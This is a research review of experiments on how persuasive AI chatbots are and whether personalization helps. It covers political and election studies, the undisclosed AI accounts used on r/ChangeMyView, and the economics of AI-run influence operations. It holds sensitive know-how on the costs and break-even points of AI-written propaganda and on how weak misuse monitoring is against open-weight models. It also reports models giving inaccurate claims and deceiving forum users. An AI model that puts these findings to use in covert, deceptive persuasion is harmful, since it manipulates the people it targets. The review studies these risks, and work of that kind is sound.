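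The claims also became less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to rate 466,769 of them, after checking its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the models were instructed to supply information, the share fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and, in one study, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The errors do not appear to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Models probably just get more claims wrong when they produce many quickly.

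The researchers estimated the effect of using every method at once by having an algorithm select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training, instructions and personal data looked most promising. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate. Personal data can account for only a small part of the 6.5-point difference.

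### What remained after a month

Participants in the first of the three studies answered questions again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation.

In the part of the study that included both conversation and a 200-word written message, conversation's advantage had almost disappeared by the later measurement. The effect of conversation fell from 8.8 points on the day to 3.2, while the effect of the message fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The later estimate for the message is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversation may have kept some advantage. Still, an operator who cares about opinions next month has much less reason to prefer conversation than the immediate results suggest.

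If the gain from personalization faded as fast as the effect of conversation, 0.15 to 0.2 points of it would remain after a month.

### Tailored messages without a conversation

Hackenburg and Margetts had already found no gain from tailoring in a 2024 experiment that used written messages instead of conversations. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues for 8,587 participants. Messages tailored to a reader's true attributes moved opinion by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing the number and type of attributes did not make tailoring more effective.

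The uncertainty around the difference is about two points in either direction, so the result is compatible with a true gain of 0.43 points. It does not show that tailoring backfires or has no effect. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their headline results suggest. The earlier one makes a gain of several points unlikely for messages of this kind, and the later one was precise enough to detect a much smaller gain.

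Argyle and colleagues tested a tailored message and conversations against a generic message. Every version changed opinions, but neither the tailored message nor the conversations did much better than the generic one. They say a language model can vary an argument while keeping the tone, style and format the same, so differences in writing quality are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from tailoring.

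Argyle and colleagues' result on conversation contradicts the *Science* paper, in which conversation was clearly more persuasive than a message. One possible reason is the size of the studies, since a smaller experiment can easily miss a difference of three points. Another is that their conversations ended after six turns, which may have limited how many facts the model could fit in. This would reduce the advantage of conversation if it persuades mainly by supplying more facts.

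### Removing personalization in a Polish election

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The Polish experiment is the most informative about personalization because in one condition the chatbot did not personalize its arguments.

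The 2,118 Polish participants talked to a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, the two candidates who later met in the runoff of the 2025 presidential election. The table shows the chatbot's effect in the standard condition, where it personalized its arguments, and how much of that effect depended on personalization. Each effect is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots, so it is larger than the difference from a neutral control group would be.

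| Outcome | Effect with personalization (points) | Part due to personalization (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Trzaskowski, first round | 9.5 | 1.8 (−4.7 to 8.3) |
| Would vote for Nawrocki, first round | 6.3 | −0.4 (−6.2 to 5.3) |
| Would vote for Trzaskowski, runoff | 11.4 | 0.8 (−5.8 to 7.4) |
| Would vote for Nawrocki, runoff | 13.3 | 3.4 (−3.6 to 10.3) |
| Likelihood of voting, Trzaskowski supporters | 4.4 | 5.2 (1.0 to 9.4) |
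| Likelihood of voting, Nawrocki supporters | −2.0 | −4.5 (−10.0 to 1.1) |

Personalization made no significant difference to whom people said they would vote for, but the intervals are very wide. They are compatible with no gain, with the 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and with a gain of five points or more. On its own, the experiment shows only that chatbots can shift stated votes considerably without personalization.

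The only sign of a larger effect from personalization is among Trzaskowski's supporters. Hearing the case for their own candidate made them say they were more likely to vote, but only when the chatbot personalized its arguments. The result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the effect is real, personalization might be better at getting supporters to vote than at converting opponents, and experiments on policy opinions would miss that benefit. But the estimate for Nawrocki's supporters is nearly as large in the opposite direction. It is hard to see why personalization would motivate one candidate's supporters and discourage the other's, so at least one of the two estimates is probably a fluke.

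Removing facts reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect more than removing personalization did. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, each standard chatbot shifted preferences towards its candidate by about 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots told to avoid facts and evidence shifted preferences by 1.9 points for Trzaskowski and 0.4 for Nawrocki, and the second figure is not distinguishable from zero. In Canada, the same instruction roughly halved the effect for both the Liberal leader Mark Carney and the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre.

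### How persuasive are newer models?

All these studies used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven later models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

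In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8.

These numbers are much larger than the 8.5 points in the *Science* paper, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people on each side of the issue, so their figures mean that a net 12 to 19 people in every 100 switched sides. They also included only people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start, who have the most room to move. When Hackenburg and colleagues looked only at people who initially disagreed, their average effect was 15.2 points on the 100-point scale. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but the difference can't be measured by comparing these two papers.

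A comparison with campaign advertisements gives better evidence of progress. In the first experiment, in August 2025, four chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, while a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the human video blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier study to the new sample. That study, by Chen, Kalla and others in 2025, had found no significant difference between chatbots and advertisements in a very similar setting. The most obvious change between the two studies was the models used.

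The benchmark also suggests that supplying facts may not help every model. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* paper and found no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with it and 20.4 without it. A campaign could therefore lose far more by giving its model the wrong instructions than it could gain from personal data, and it would need its own tests to find out which instructions are wrong.

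People's beliefs about a model also affect how well it persuades them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model was less persuasive when participants had first been told that it was biased against their party. An operator who hides the source of a message avoids such a warning, at least until someone exposes the operation.

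### Can AI be both highly persuasive and no better than humans?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems at first to contradict the benchmark. It combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 in Hedges' *g*, which divides a difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be 0.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for either models or humans.

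The benchmark and the meta-analysis appear to conflict mostly because they make different comparisons. The benchmark's main figures compare a chatbot with an unrelated video, whereas the meta-analysis compares it with a human persuader. A *g* near zero in the meta-analysis therefore means that AI persuaded about as well as people did, which may be enough for an influence operation that pays writers.

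The benchmark's finding that chatbots beat advertisements by about seven points conflicts with the average from Hölbling and colleagues, for several likely reasons. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so their newest model was Claude 3.7, and almost half of their twelve estimates involve versions of GPT-3. Most of the estimates concern single messages instead of conversations. The human persuasion used for comparison ranged from written health messages to people who earned money for persuading. About three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences rather than chance, so we can't learn much about any one comparison from their average.

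The benchmark's comparison also gave the chatbots an advantage. The median conversation in the first experiment included 614 words from the chatbot over seven turns, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. Some of the difference may come from the extra time and material. The difference would still matter to a campaign that could get people to spend the time.

Neither result provides much evidence about tailoring, because only one of the seven studies gave a model personal data. That study, a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, found a benefit, but this doesn't establish whether tailoring would have helped in the other six.

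### Does every conversation already adapt to the person?

A serious objection to the figure of 0.43 points is that it may understate what tailoring contributes. A chatbot can adapt to what a person tells it without a profile, so the *Science* paper may have compared conversations tailored from the start with conversations that became tailored after a turn or two.

The study's figures put rough limits on how much tailoring could add if it includes adapting to the person during the conversation. Conversation was about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than a written message, and knowing the person in advance added 0.4 points. Tailoring in this broad sense would therefore be worth between 0.4 points, if adaptation explained none of conversation's advantage, and up to about 4 points, if it explained all of it.

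Part of the case for a high figure is that chatbots tailor their arguments without being asked. Chen and colleagues had a language model read samples of the conversations in their study and identify the persuasion strategies used. Two of the ten strategies were forms of tailoring: asking about the user's situation and responding directly to what the user had said. A model then rated all 4,790 conversations for each strategy. Both forms of tailoring were associated with larger changes of opinion, while rebutting the user and hedging were associated with smaller ones. But people who are open to persuasion probably say more and give the chatbot more to respond to, which would produce the same correlation even if tailoring had no effect.

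Several findings suggest a lower figure. A written message cannot adapt to the reader's responses, so comparing tailored and generic messages should show the full benefit of tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts found no such benefit, and neither did Argyle and colleagues. The best reply is that a list of attributes is a poor substitute for hearing someone's actual objection. Knowing that a woman is a 40-year-old nurse does not reveal that she worries about the air outside a school. But the simplest method in the *Science* paper did supply participants' own explanations of their views, and its effect was similar to those of the other methods.

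Instructions that made the chatbot pay more attention to the person also failed. One of the eight sets of instructions was based on deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks at length about the other person's views. Another had the model connect its case to the participant's moral values. These were 1.5 and 0.8 points less persuasive, respectively, than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the techniques may work better for humans, whose empathy people may find more convincing. For the chatbots, at least, listening seems to have taken time away from presenting evidence.

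People also reveal little in these conversations. In both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the median participant typed 68 words in total. A participant may reveal their main objection in one sentence, but 68 words give a model far less to adapt to than readers might expect from a "personalized conversation". Conversation is more persuasive than a 200-word message, but a simpler explanation than personalization is that the chatbot writes much more.

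The existing experiments cannot separate these explanations, but a fairly simple one could. One group could talk to a chatbot while a second reads transcripts of those conversations, so that each reader sees the same facts at the same length, adapted to somebody else. A third group could talk to a chatbot that ignores what they type and works through a fixed set of arguments, to test whether taking part matters in itself. Until then, the total effect of adapting to a person in conversation is uncertain, although the evidence on written messages and on listening makes the lower half of the range more plausible.

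For an operator deciding whether to collect personal data, the size of the hidden adaptation matters less than it might seem. If it is large, conversation is more valuable and advance profiles are less so, because people supply the useful information themselves. The best available estimate of what a profile adds once the person is already talking is still 0.43 points.

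## Where has personalization worked, and why do the studies disagree?

The results on personalization conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different units and comparisons. The large political experiments showed a pooled gain of 0.43 points, which looks tiny beside some of the best-known results on AI persuasion. In one debate experiment, a model with personal data raised the odds of agreement by 81.2%. Other researchers found that people prefer advertisements written to suit their personality.

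### The debate experiment

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side of a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

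The 81.2% figure is the increase in the odds of agreement when people debated GPT-4 with personal data rather than a human without it. Odds are the share of people who agree divided by the share who do not, so converting the increase into percentage points requires a starting share. The regression in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), implies that about 25% of people, averaged over the possible starting views, ended a debate with a human on their opponent's side of the scale. This gives starting odds of 25 to 75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 1.812 raises the odds to 0.60, which is a share of about 38%.

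| Opponent | Change in odds | Odds | Share on the opponent's side afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no personal data | – | 0.33 | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, no personal data | +21.9% | 0.41 | 28.9% |
| GPT-4, with personal data | +81.2% | 0.60 | 37.6% |

So the 81.2% amounts to about 13 more people persuaded in every 100. GPT-4 would have persuaded about four of them without any personal data, so personalization added 8.8 percentage points.

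The large political experiments averaged opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of counting people on each side. Salvi and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, in which GPT-4 with personal data moved opinion 0.36 points further than a human did on a five-point scale. The lowest and highest answers on that scale are four points apart, so 0.36 is equivalent to 9 points out of 100. If personal data accounted for the same share of this effect as it did of the change in log odds, it added roughly 6 points, about 14 times the pooled estimate.

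However, this gain is very uncertain. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* traced this result to a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, and the 95% interval for the change in odds runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. For the 8.8-point gain in the table, that corresponds to a range of −0.6 to about 19 points. GPT-4 with personal data still outperformed human debaters, but the experiment no longer shows that the personal data was the reason.

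*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) had already overstated the result. It describes models as about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics, but the 80% is the models' advantage over humans, not over models without that information.

The debate format may also have favored personalization. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the facts that made chatbots persuasive in the larger experiments. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is space for only one. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalized and generic debates, and suspect that the model used the personal data to choose which issues to raise.

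### Messages matched to personality

Most of the evidence on personality comes from people's ratings of advertisements. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which British participants each rated ten political advertisements and answered a questionnaire on openness to experience, the trait of seeking out new ideas and activities. Two of the studies used real Facebook advertisements. For the other two, GPT-3 or ChatGPT rewrote each advertisement in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it.

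People gave slightly higher ratings to advertisements that matched their openness. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating on a five-point scale by about 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and by 0.07 to 0.08 for the real advertisements. The effect for GPT-3's versions narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the four studies included a generic message, so they measure the advantage of a good match over a bad one, but not over a message written for everyone.

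*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a broader series of experiments in which researchers matched AI-written messages to people's psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were statistically significant. The most relevant experiment compared tailored advertisements with generic ones among 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant.

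The comparison is fair in principle, but the generic advertisement was probably weak. The researchers asked ChatGPT for "a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome" and picked one of five results at random. The tailored version came from a more detailed request, and any extra detail might have improved the advertisement. A real campaign would at least test several generic versions and use the best one. Participants also didn't have to pay for the trip.

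### Donations and the cost of wrong tailoring

Caffier and colleagues ran two donation experiments with very small amounts of real money, and only the second found a gain from tailoring. Participants in that study gave 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus to the average tailored post and 11.1% to the average generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine posts written by humans and by AI. The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so tailoring may have shifted money between posts without increasing total donations.

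These experiments are more informative about mistakes in targeting. Each participant also saw posts written for someone who differed from them in age, sex, politics and religiosity. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. In the first study, these mismatched posts raised about a tenth less than generic ones. In the second, they raised about as much as generic posts but received fewer likes.

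The penalty in likes was specific to the AI's posts. If a like counts as 1 and a dislike as −1, the AI's posts in the second study averaged 0.65 when generic, 0.68 when correctly tailored and 0.46 when wrongly tailored. Wrong tailoring therefore lost about six times as much as correct tailoring gained. If an operator's profiles are right for a share p of the audience, tailoring breaks even when

**0.68p + 0.46(1 − p) = 0.65**

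which gives p ≈ 0.86. An operator who guessed correctly less than 86% of the time would get more likes by sending everyone the AI's generic post.

That threshold is probably too strict for real campaigns, because few profiles would be wrong about everything at once. The second study also found no such penalty for donations. Still, most experiments ask participants directly about themselves, while an operator usually has to guess or buy the information. Experiments with accurate profiles therefore probably overstate what an operator would gain.

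Posts by human writers did not show the same drop in likes when they reached the wrong audience. Perhaps the model followed the instruction to tailor its posts more thoroughly than the people did, which would make its mistakes more obvious.

### A field test of personalized advertisements

Researchers can use social media advertisements to test whether people respond when nobody is paying them to read. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a field test published in 2026 by El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, ran AI-written advertisements for a travel article on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom, with versions for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55. Some versions adapted the tone to the group, some introduced themes associated with the group, and some stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest its members. For comparison, each group also had a generic advertisement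 and one with only a picture.

Personalization did not consistently increase likes, comments, shares and other engagement. Of the older adults who saw a version in a tone meant for them, 14% engaged with it, compared with 19% for the generic advertisement.

El Fraihi and colleagues report that personalized advertisements were generally cheaper per engagement, but their results are only weak evidence that tailoring lowers costs. In every group, a personalized version was the cheapest or tied for cheapest. Among young adults, for example, the cheapest version cost €0.10 per engagement and the generic one €0.13. But each group had three personalized versions and only one generic one, so a personalized version was more likely to come out cheapest by luck. Of the twelve personalized versions, six cost less than the generic one, three cost the same and three cost more. Among women, the advertisement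 with no text cost as little as the personalized ones.

As in the personality-matched Facebook campaigns of 2017, differences in engagement may also reflect which people Meta's algorithm chose to show each advertisement.

El Fraihi and colleagues examined those choices directly by running the advertisements without selecting an audience and recording whom Meta showed them to. Men made up 62.7% of the people who saw the picture alone, but only 54.4% when the text had a tone meant for women. Emphasizing the parts of the article that might appeal to young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. But adapting the tone or themes to older adults cut their share from 14% to about 8%.

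Personalization can therefore affect exposure even when it doesn't make people more likely to respond. But the effect was unpredictable, and advertisers can often tell a platform directly which groups they want to reach.

### The Reddit experiment

The most realistic and least ethical test of AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with the forum's members. According to the extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

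| Source of the replies | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the user's inferred attributes | 18.0% |
| AI with only the user's post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on past successful replies | 9.0% |
| Human members | 2.7% |

AI replies earned deltas far more often than human ones, but personal data added only 1.2 points. The researchers discarded more than half of the posts because they had been deleted, which left 478. If the three AI groups were of similar size, the margin of error on the 1.2-point gain is about plus or minus eight points. The result is therefore consistent with no gain at all or with one as large as Salvi and colleagues estimated.

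Even the "generic" replies responded to each user's own argument, because the model had the whole post, in which the user had explained their reasoning. Another model also picked the best of 16 drafts for each reply. The generic replies were therefore a demanding baseline, and adding a list of the user's attributes had less room to improve on them.

The forum's members never agreed to take part, and the researchers planned to tell them only after the experiment ended. The researchers had a model infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts, then argued with them through accounts that did not disclose their use of AI. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers reviewed every comment for harmful content, but reviewing comments does not replace consent, especially when the purpose is to change people's opinions.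 After a public outcry in 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the study, so its results can't be checked against a full paper.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Much of the disagreement comes from small samples. Judging by the corrected interval, personalization in the debate experiment had to raise the odds by about 53%, or a little over nine points in the table above, to reach statistical significance. An experiment of that size will usually miss a small gain or, like the small study of anti-Biden advertisements, exaggerate it. Some other experiments had far fewer participants, and Timm and colleagues' had only 33. Their most persuasive chatbot changed opinions in 51% of debates, compared with 32% for a written human argument, but it combined personal data with invented statistics and a live debate, so the effect of the personal data alone is unknown.

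Sample size cannot explain why the personality studies disagree, because they collected thousands of ratings. The choice of comparison matters more. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, the AI's correctly tailored posts scored 0.22 higher for likes than its wrongly tailored ones, but only 0.03 higher than its generic ones, so most of the first difference reflects the harm from a bad match.

The use of ratings explains the disagreement less completely. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* defends ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and their attitudes or intentions, which still leaves room for large errors. In the British advertising test, men, women and young adults said in a survey that they preferred the generic advertisement, but it did no better with those groups on Meta. Ratings can also miss a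 benefit. Participants in the second donation study rated the AI's tailored and generic posts almost identically, even though the tailored posts raised more money overall. So ratings seem to add error in both directions instead of always exaggerating the gain from personalization.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, so the small effects on engagement don't mean that AI can only change what people say. Those conversations are a much stronger intervention than a line of advertising text.

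Tailoring may work best on subjects people care little about, but an experiment by Salvi and colleagues provides little evidence for this. They divided their topics into three groups according to how strong people's opinions were. GPT-4 with personal data had a clear advantage over humans on the low- and medium-strength topics but not on the high-strength ones, where the estimate was +64.2% with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. That interval includes the overall figure of 81.2%, so the groups may not have differed at all. The grouping is also odd, with abortion and the death penalty among the low-strength topics and school uniforms among the high-strength ones. It was based on ratings from a small preliminary survey, which correlated very poorly with the strength of participants' actual opinions, according to the earlier version of the paper.

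The type of personal data does not explain the pattern either. Tailoring to demographics produced a large but uncertain gain in the debates, no detectable gain in Hackenburg and Margetts' written messages, and mixed results in the donation studies. Tailoring to personality seemed to help sell a trip to Rome but not sneakers. In the large political experiments, using participants' own explanations of their views added little.

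Defenders of personalization argue that researchers have not yet tested it at its best. Two of them, Teeny and Matz, warned in a letter against treating Hackenburg and Margetts' result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, noting that they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it. The later experiments with 19 models address part of this objection, but the models received only short profiles, and the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation.

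### Could richer data help?

A person's past messages can reveal much more than their age or party. The Reddit experiment did not really test whether using such details makes a reply more persuasive, because it reduced up to 100 of a user's posts and comments to five attributes before generating a reply. If a user had once written about her daughter's asthma, that summary would have left it out.

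*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested replies that a language model wrote to abusive Reddit comments. Some versions drew on ten of the commenter's earlier posts. About 4,800 crowd workers judged the replies. When they saw no extra context, they rated replies based on both those posts and the preceding messages in the thread as more likely to persuade the commenter than a generic reply. Replies based only on the thread did nearly as well, and when judges saw the context, only those replies had a significant advantage over the generic one. Several more elaborate versions did worse than the generic reply.

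This gives modest support for personalizing messages with what someone has just said, and less for using their history. The crowd workers were also guessing how someone else would react. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to hateful posts could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) offers evidence more favorable to personalization. In this benchmark, models tried to persuade simulated clients and did significantly better when they could see the client's full profile. Longer conversations did not necessarily improve personalization. But another model scored the conversations, and automated judgments can differ from human ones. In Cima and colleagues' study, rankings based on automated text measures were negatively correlated with human rankings.

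Personalization can also use data from the body instead of past behaviour. In Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size. They moved towards its position in 53% of conversations when it had this data and 26% when it did not. But the chatbot with sensor data was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked questions less often, so the additional persuasion may have come from this change in style. Few operators could obtain such data.

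How much people differ limits the gain from targeting, even with perfect data. A long history should help most with a single written message, because the recipient can't reply with their real objection.

### Memory and long relationships

Chatbots can already remember earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* describes personalizing them through either memory or a survey, and notes that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini also let users supply personal information directly. Memory has an advantage over a profile for persuasion because it can record which arguments have already failed. A chatbot might remember that the nurse dismissed the argument about the cost of the driving charge but hesitated when it mentioned the night buses.

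*MERIT* (2026) proposes a system of this kind for conversations with the same person over several years. The system keeps separate records of what they discussed, how receptive the person seems, which strategies worked and what concessions the two sides made. This would give an operator feedback political campaigns rarely get, but the feedback would be unreliable, because someone may say "good point" to end a conversation without having changed their view.

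A long relationship could also raise the limit itself. People might come to trust a chatbot that has helped them for months and accept arguments from it that they would reject from a stranger. Not all of this gain would come from personalization, because a friendly chatbot with no memory might earn some of the same trust.

The closest test shows how difficult it is to use such a relationship. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment with 3,160 people, in which an AI assistant tried to influence one group's views on universal basic income. Only 44% of that group had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person, or about 2.7 among those who had any. People did not often bring up basic income, which limited the assistant's chances to argue.

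The small effect is therefore weak evidence of what dozens of persuasive conversations would do. It does suggest that an operator can't just wait for a political subject to come up, but a chatbot that keeps raising one might annoy people or make them suspicious.

### Language and dialect

The debate, donation, Reddit and advertising experiments used English, so they do not show how much a message gains from using the recipient's first language or dialect. If someone cannot read English, translating a message into their own language could account for its entire persuasive effect. But one good translation would work for everyone who speaks the same language, so it adapts the message to a group rather than to an individual.

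Dialect might make a message even more effective by making the sender seem local. It could also sound false and reduce engagement. In the British advertisements, a tone meant for older adults made them engage less. Dialect is best compared with a fluent message in the standard language, because comparing it with a clumsy translation would make it look more effective than it is.

Of these untested possibilities, memory combined with a long relationship seems the most likely to raise the gain well above 0.43 points. It could improve both the choice of argument and the recipient's trust, and no experiment has yet combined it with frequent persuasion. Long message histories might make single messages more persuasive, but existing results are not encouraging. A decisive experiment would give people the same assistant for several months, turn its memory on for a randomly chosen group, and have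 it try to persuade both groups equally often.

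## Which costs of an influence operation does AI remove, and which remain?

Even a gain of half a percentage point could be worth having if tailoring costs almost nothing. But besides writing, an operator has to budget for translation, audience data, accounts to post from, distribution, management, and the losses if the operation is exposed. If writing was only a small part of the total cost, making it free won't reduce that total much.

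### What the Internet Research Agency paid for

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans on social media, left an unusually detailed record of its finances. It was part of a larger Russian effort called Project Lakhta. US prosecutors charged the project's chief accountant in 2018. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), by the FBI agent on the case, puts the project's spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Only part of this was spent on targeting the United States, because the project also targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union.

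The project planned to spend more than $10 million in the first half of 2018. Its budgets for those six months included about $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram advertisements, and $18,000 for bloggers and developing Twitter accounts, which together came to less than 1% of the total. The project also paid for office rent, rubbish collection, domain names, software and activists.

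Much of the rest probably went to staff. The IRA employed hundreds of people, from the creators of fake personas to technical and administrative workers, according to the Justice Department. By July 2016, more than 80 of them worked on the American campaign.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a 2014 press article that put the agency's annual budget at $10 million and its staff at 600, with half the money set aside for cash payments, probably salaries. If so, the average salary was about $8,300 a year, and 80 people would have cost about $670,000 a year.

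These figures limit how much AI could have saved. If half the budget went to pay, every employee wrote posts, and a language model cut the cost of writing by 70% (about the most Musser expects), total spending would have fallen by 35%. The real saving from cheaper writing would have been smaller, because the payroll also included designers, analysts, IT staff and accountants. But current models could do some of their work too.

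### What a post costs to write

Musser modelled the cost of short social media posts. The structure of the model is still useful, but its prices are out of date. The wages come from reports on Russian operations between 2014 and 2022, and the language model prices date from 2023.

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage of a writer | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
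| α | How many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Inference cost, the cost of running the model to produce one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of the model's posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | 0 to 1 |

A human-written post costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour (w/L). This ranges from 6 cents to $1.91, with an expected value of 44 cents. The range is wide partly because the work varied. Cyber Front Z, a later operation that seems to have links to the IRA, expected 200 comments per shift, while the IRA's Twitter staff wrote only about five or six tweets an hour.

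If a person checks a model's posts instead of writing them, that person gets through αL posts an hour, so each check costs w/(αL). The operator also pays IC for each post. Since only a share p is usable, the operator has to divide the sum by p to get the cost of one usable post. Using the model is therefore cheaper when

**(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L**

Suppose checking is five times faster than writing (α = 5), generating a post costs 1 cent, and half the posts are usable. With w/L at 44 cents, a usable post costs (8.8 + 1)/0.5, or about 20 cents. That is less than half the cost of writing it by hand, but human labour still accounts for about 90% of the 20 cents.

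In this example, the model would break even if only 22% of its posts were usable. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges in the table and found an average threshold of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Most of the uncertainty comes from α. Musser had to take its range from studies of programmers who used AI to write code, and those studies may be a poor guide to propaganda.

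An operator using a model whose posts are usable 75% of the time would save about two thirds of the cost of writing, or $3 million over 10 million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. In the data Twitter released on operations up to 2021, Musser found only three countries whose operators had passed 10 million posts: Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. At the same rate, an operator would save about $3,000 on a campaign of 10,000 posts.

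AI removes some of the separate cost of translation, because a model can write directly in the audience's language. An operator no longer needs a fluent writer for each country. But checking the posts still requires someone who knows the language well, and Musser warned that models might struggle with the way small communities talk.

### Monitoring and custom models

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser assumes that an operator whose account is closed loses between half an hour and two hours of staff time, worth $6.84 on average. If the operator's only alternative were to write by hand, the company would have to detect misuse in about 4% of individual outputs to make the model not worth using. A detection rate below 0.1% would make almost no difference.

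Open-weight models weaken this deterrent because the operator can switch to one of them. Musser calculates that even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts if the best open-weight model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one and both produce usable posts more than half the time. Elsewhere Musser gives $740,000 for two models whose posts are usable 75% and 70% of the time, but the paper's formula gives about $100,000, which seems more reliable.

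Musser also asks whether an operator should build its own model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for $600 pays off after 130,000 posts according to one passage of the paper, and after 250,000 according to another. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million becomes cheaper than fine-tuning only after about 410 million posts. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government produces 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost. Open-weight models have also improved greatly since 2023, which further weakens the case for a custom model.

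### A million different messages

Tailoring increases the amount of writing an operator needs. One generic message can go to a million people, so writing it costs almost nothing per reader. Writing a million tailored messages by hand would cost about $440,000 at Musser's prices, and probably more, because the writer would first have to read something about each recipient. The model could produce them for about $10,000 if nobody checked the results, or about $196,000 with a human check, as in the example above.

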